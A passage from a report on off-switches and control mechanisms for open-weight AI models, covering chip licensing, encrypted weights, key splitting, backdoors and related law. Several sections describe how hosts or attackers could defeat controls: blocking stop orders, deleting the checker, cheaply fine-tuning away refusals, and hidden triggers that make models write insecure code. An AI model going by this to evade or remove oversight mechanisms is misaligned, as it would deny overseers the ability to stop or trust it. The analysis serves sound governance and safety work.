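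A host can defeat a signed stop order by blocking it, but a licensed chip stops if the host blocks its messages, because it can't run without a current licence. Unlike a model's weights, the chip also has a memory. It counts its own operations to tell when a licence has run out, so it doesn't rely on the host's clock. Each licence must also match a new random number from the chip, so the host can't reuse an old licence.

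Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, and would find no secret key on the chip. Petrie assesses these attacks by argument, not by experiment. An earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), puts the licence check in firmware, the software built into a chip, so that an update could add it to chips already sold. This design would be available much sooner, but Petrie warns that a skilled physical attack on a single point could defeat it.

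*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes a version of chip licensing in which an unlicensed chip keeps running at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using licences as a "pause button" for large training runs and identifies forged licences as a key risk.

A chip licence is poorly suited to controlling a single open-weight model, though, because it also stops everything else on the chip and does nothing about chips sold without the lock. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, while Model V, the invented virology model, takes up about 16 GB and so would fit on a single gaming graphics card.

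*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests a narrower measure: chips would log training runs and limit the size of any run they can't verify. This could expose a secret attempt to train a large model, but it is unlikely to stop anyone from removing a refusal. By the usual rule of thumb, the fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training Model V takes more than 50,000 times as many. A limit low enough to block that attack would also prevent a hospital from fine-tuning the model on its notes.

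### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. In principle, anyone could run an encrypted model on an ordinary machine, without an enclave, and still be unable to read its weights.

Running a model under encryption is still far too slow. *THOR* (Moon et al., 2024) took about ten minutes on one data-centre processor to run a model with 110 million parameters on 128 tokens, which takes milliseconds without encryption. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, Model V would need around 12 hours for the same text. Newer methods have probably narrowed the gap, but *THOR* encrypted only the user's text, and encrypting the weights as well would be slower.

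Faster computers also won't solve the problem of who holds the key. In the standard schemes, the key that decrypts the answers also decrypts the weights, so the user can't have it and would have to send every encrypted answer to the key holder for decryption. This would be an excellent off-switch, since the key holder could stop the model by not replying and could refuse to release a harmful answer. But it amounts to a hosted service run on customers' computers.

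### Is the release still open?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* defines an open-weight model as one that other people can download, run and adapt without depending on a central provider. Encrypted weights don't meet this definition because the user can't study them and needs the developer's permission to run them.

With chip licences, by contrast, researchers can still read and edit the weight file, but they can run it on a locked chip only while the authority keeps signing licences.

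| Design | What the key holder can stop | What an attacker gains by breaking one chip | Can anyone read and edit the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in an enclave | The model, on every approved chip | A readable copy that anyone can then run | No |
| Chip licence | Everything running on the chip | One unlocked chip | Yes |
| Computation on encrypted data | Every answer | Nothing, since the user's chip holds no key | No |

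The enclave suits Model V's vetted laboratories best. The developer could publish the general model and give the laboratories the virology module in encrypted form, to run on approved machines. The laboratories could then use the module but would find it hard to leak.

### One key or several

A developer who uses one key for every control has less to guard, but a single theft then exposes them all. The stop key and the unlocking key should at least be separate, because laboratories may use an unlocking key every day, while the stop key can stay offline for years.

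Petrie recommends a different signing key for each batch of chips. With a million chips in 20 batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 chips. Limiting that to 10,000 chips, the scale of misuse that Petrie wants to prevent, would take 100 batches. A model developer can only change keys between releases, because everyone who downloads a release gets the same file.

If someone destroyed every copy of a licensing key, the chips that depend on it would stop working permanently, so Petrie advises keeping encrypted backups in several places. Nobody can stop the copies of a released model if its developer loses the stop key.

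### Splitting a key among five parties

One person with a key can misuse it, lose it or hand it over under pressure. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way around this. His method divides a key into shares so that any three of five holders can rebuild it, but any two learn nothing about it. It works because three points determine a parabola and two do not.

Suppose the key is the number 42. All arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The developer picks two random numbers, here 15 and 7, and forms

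f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x² (mod 97)

Each holder gets the value of f at one point:

| Holder | x | Share f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 64 |
| National regulator | 2 | 3 |
| Foreign regulator | 3 | 53 |
| University | 4 | 20 |
| Users' association | 5 | 1 |

The key is f(0). For the holders at points 1, 2 and 3, the formula for a parabola through three points gives

f(0) = 3·64 − 3·3 + 53 = 236 = 42 (mod 97)

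Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. The holders at points 2, 3 and 4 compute 6·3 − 8·53 + 3·20 = −346, which is also 42 modulo 97. With only two shares, each of the 97 possible keys fits exactly one parabola, so two holders can't tell which key is right. A real key has about 77 digits, too many to guess.

Suppose a key is split among five holders and any three shares are enough to use it. If each holder has a 5% chance of having their share stolen, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 0.12%. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, at least three are available 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single holder. These figures assume that failures are independent. Five organisations that use the same brand of vault or answer to the same government could fail together, so the protection they provide is closer to that of one holder than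 that of five independent ones.

Rebuilding the key on one computer would briefly expose it to whoever controls that computer. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each holder use their own share to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into a normal signature, so the complete key never has to exist on any machine and the checker in the model doesn't need to change. Threshold versions of quantum-resistant signatures are less mature, which is a drawback for a verification key that has to last as long as the model.

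Splitting a key among five organisations suits the stop key much better than the unlocking key. Stopping every copy of a model is rare and drastic, so waiting a few hours for three of the organisations to agree may be acceptable. But once a laboratory has unlocked a copy, it can leak that copy without asking any of them.

### Why nobody can revoke a leaked key

The developer can publish Model V again with a new verification key, but the copies already downloaded will accept the old one for as long as they exist. Websites also replace their keys regularly, but browsers can look up whether an old key is still valid, while a released model can't look anything up. A signed message cancelling the old key wouldn't help, because it wouldn't be retained after the conversation ended.

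The five holders can replace their shares without changing the key. They add a new random parabola that equals zero at 0, which changes every share but leaves f(0) at 42. Old shares can't be combined with new ones to recover the key, so one or two shares stolen before the change are no use with shares stolen after it. This also works when a holder leaves, as long as the others delete their old shares. Replacing the shares doesn't help once someone has the whole key.

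If the stop key leaks, honest hosts can protect themselves only by filtering out stop orders or deleting the mechanism that checks them. A leaked stop key can therefore do more harm when that mechanism is harder to remove. A leaked unlocking key is worse in another way, because people running copies for harmful purposes have no reason to block its use.

Hardware offers more remedies for a stolen key, depending on the design. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG chips could stop running unless they get a firmware update about every three months, which could also replace a stolen key. Petrie's security blocks have the public key wired into the circuit, which prevents anyone from replacing it but means that a stolen private key works on that batch permanently.

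### A switch is also a backdoor

An off-switch, like a backdoor, lets an outsider change what a program does on someone else's computer. Users have to trust that the switch only stops the model.

How much people can check depends on the type of switch. A signature checker built by hand is a separate part of the network, so an expert can confirm that a valid order replaces the output with a stop notice and does nothing else. A learned trigger is spread through the weights, and a phrase that stops the model in every test could still make it write insecure code in another setting. Even a clean, documented checker doesn't rule out hidden behaviour elsewhere in the file, since some backdoors are undetectable, at least in simple networks.

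### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The fullest public argument on this subject is about chips. In August 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In the United States, a lawmaker had proposed mandatory location checks and start-up restrictions to prevent chips from being smuggled to China, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

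Nvidia argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to seize. Its chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so an attack could cause damage far beyond AI. The company also rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, as a historical example. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could decrypt them with stored copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws that allowed tampering, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

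Proponents such as Petrie point out that economic and strategic pressures put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where thieves or smugglers can divert them, and that a developer might discover that a common training method produces dangerous systems. Petrie and colleagues add that rival states won't limit their own AI development unless they can verify that others are doing the same, and that there is no outside inspector they all trust. A chip with an open, auditable design could serve as that inspector. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control its rules, and the proposal allows for some uses that no later rule could block.

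The two sides disagree less about secrecy than it seems. Nvidia writes that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", and the proponents' designs are public. Unlike Clipper, their licensed chips contain only a public key, and the authority doesn't need to read anyone's data. Nvidia sells chips in both countries and has a commercial interest in reassuring buyers, but the single point of failure it describes is still a serious objection. Thousands of security blocks on a chip don't help if someone steals the key that signs the licences. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign together.

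The harder objection is that owners would no longer control what they bought. Requiring a quorum of signers doesn't resolve this. Petrie also leaves how to decide who gets a licence outside the scope of the design, though that is probably the most important question for a hospital or a foreign government.

### Fear of foreign control

Governments already suspect foreign models of having hidden controls. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The two chairmen warn that a company adopting a model also takes on the influence of those who trained it, and that others can adapt and rename the model until its origin is hard to trace. They compare these models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove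 from American networks.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committee chairmen want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to introduce a standard for tracing where a model comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, and that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. If such a model contained a working off-switch, its developer could cause months of disruption with one message.

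There is little public evidence of deliberate switches. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) relays Rest of World's reporting that no one had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model as of August 2026. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. That resembles a trigger, but it could be an accidental effect of training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that dependence on Chinese models gives Beijing leverage even if nobody there uses it.

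Chinese officials have similar fears about American software. *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), a July Global Times editorial republished by People's Daily Online, cited a government warning about backdoor vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The editorial called for China to control its whole supply chain.

The House chairmen also complain that safeguards on Chinese models are too easy to remove. Bot Mutiny reports that removing them from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. If a Chinese developer built a keyed control that nobody could strip, it would resolve this complaint but make the complaint about foreign influence much worse. An American developer would face the same reaction abroad.

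### Secret or documented

The one real advantage of a secret off-switch is that people don't try to remove something they don't know about. But ordinary fine-tuning may erase a learned switch by accident, a scanner may find it, or an employee may reveal it. Users who discovered one undisclosed switch would have good reason to suspect the developer's other models.

A secret switch is also less useful in an emergency, because willing hosts can't cooperate with a mechanism they don't know about. Outside testers can't check it for false stops, and a hospital that uses the model can't plan for a shutdown.

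The case for disclosure seems much stronger than the case against it. Documentation helps attackers by revealing that there is a checker to delete and a message format to filter. But Model V's specification assumes that attackers have a full description of the method, so a design that fails once it is public doesn't meet the specification.

Useful documentation would give the verification key, the location of the checker and the exact effect of a valid order. It would also name the key holders, state how many of them must agree and under what conditions, and explain how a host can appeal. The holders could publish every order they sign so users can see how often the switch is used. The secret key and any trigger phrase have to stay private.

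### What the law has asked for

The best-known shutdown clause is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would also have had to describe when they would use the shutdown and consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

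California's SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies, where the developer controlled them. A developer who published its weights would therefore have complied by turning off its own machines, without doing anything about copies that other people ran. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes a separate duty for operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, has no shutdown clause.

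California returned to the idea in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order giving state agencies until November 16 to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for the most advanced models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The order doesn't itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

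The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Whoever operates the system controls this button, while a keyed off-switch is controlled by the key holder rather than the operator. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

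Separate rules cover general-purpose models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Commission treats 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and that the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, which brings stricter duties. At 7.2 × 10²³ operations, Model V would fall between the two thresholds. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and removing a refusal usually takes too little computation to count as significant.

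Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over such models began in August 2026. A company that hosts its model can comply within hours, but one that has published the weights can only take down its own download page.
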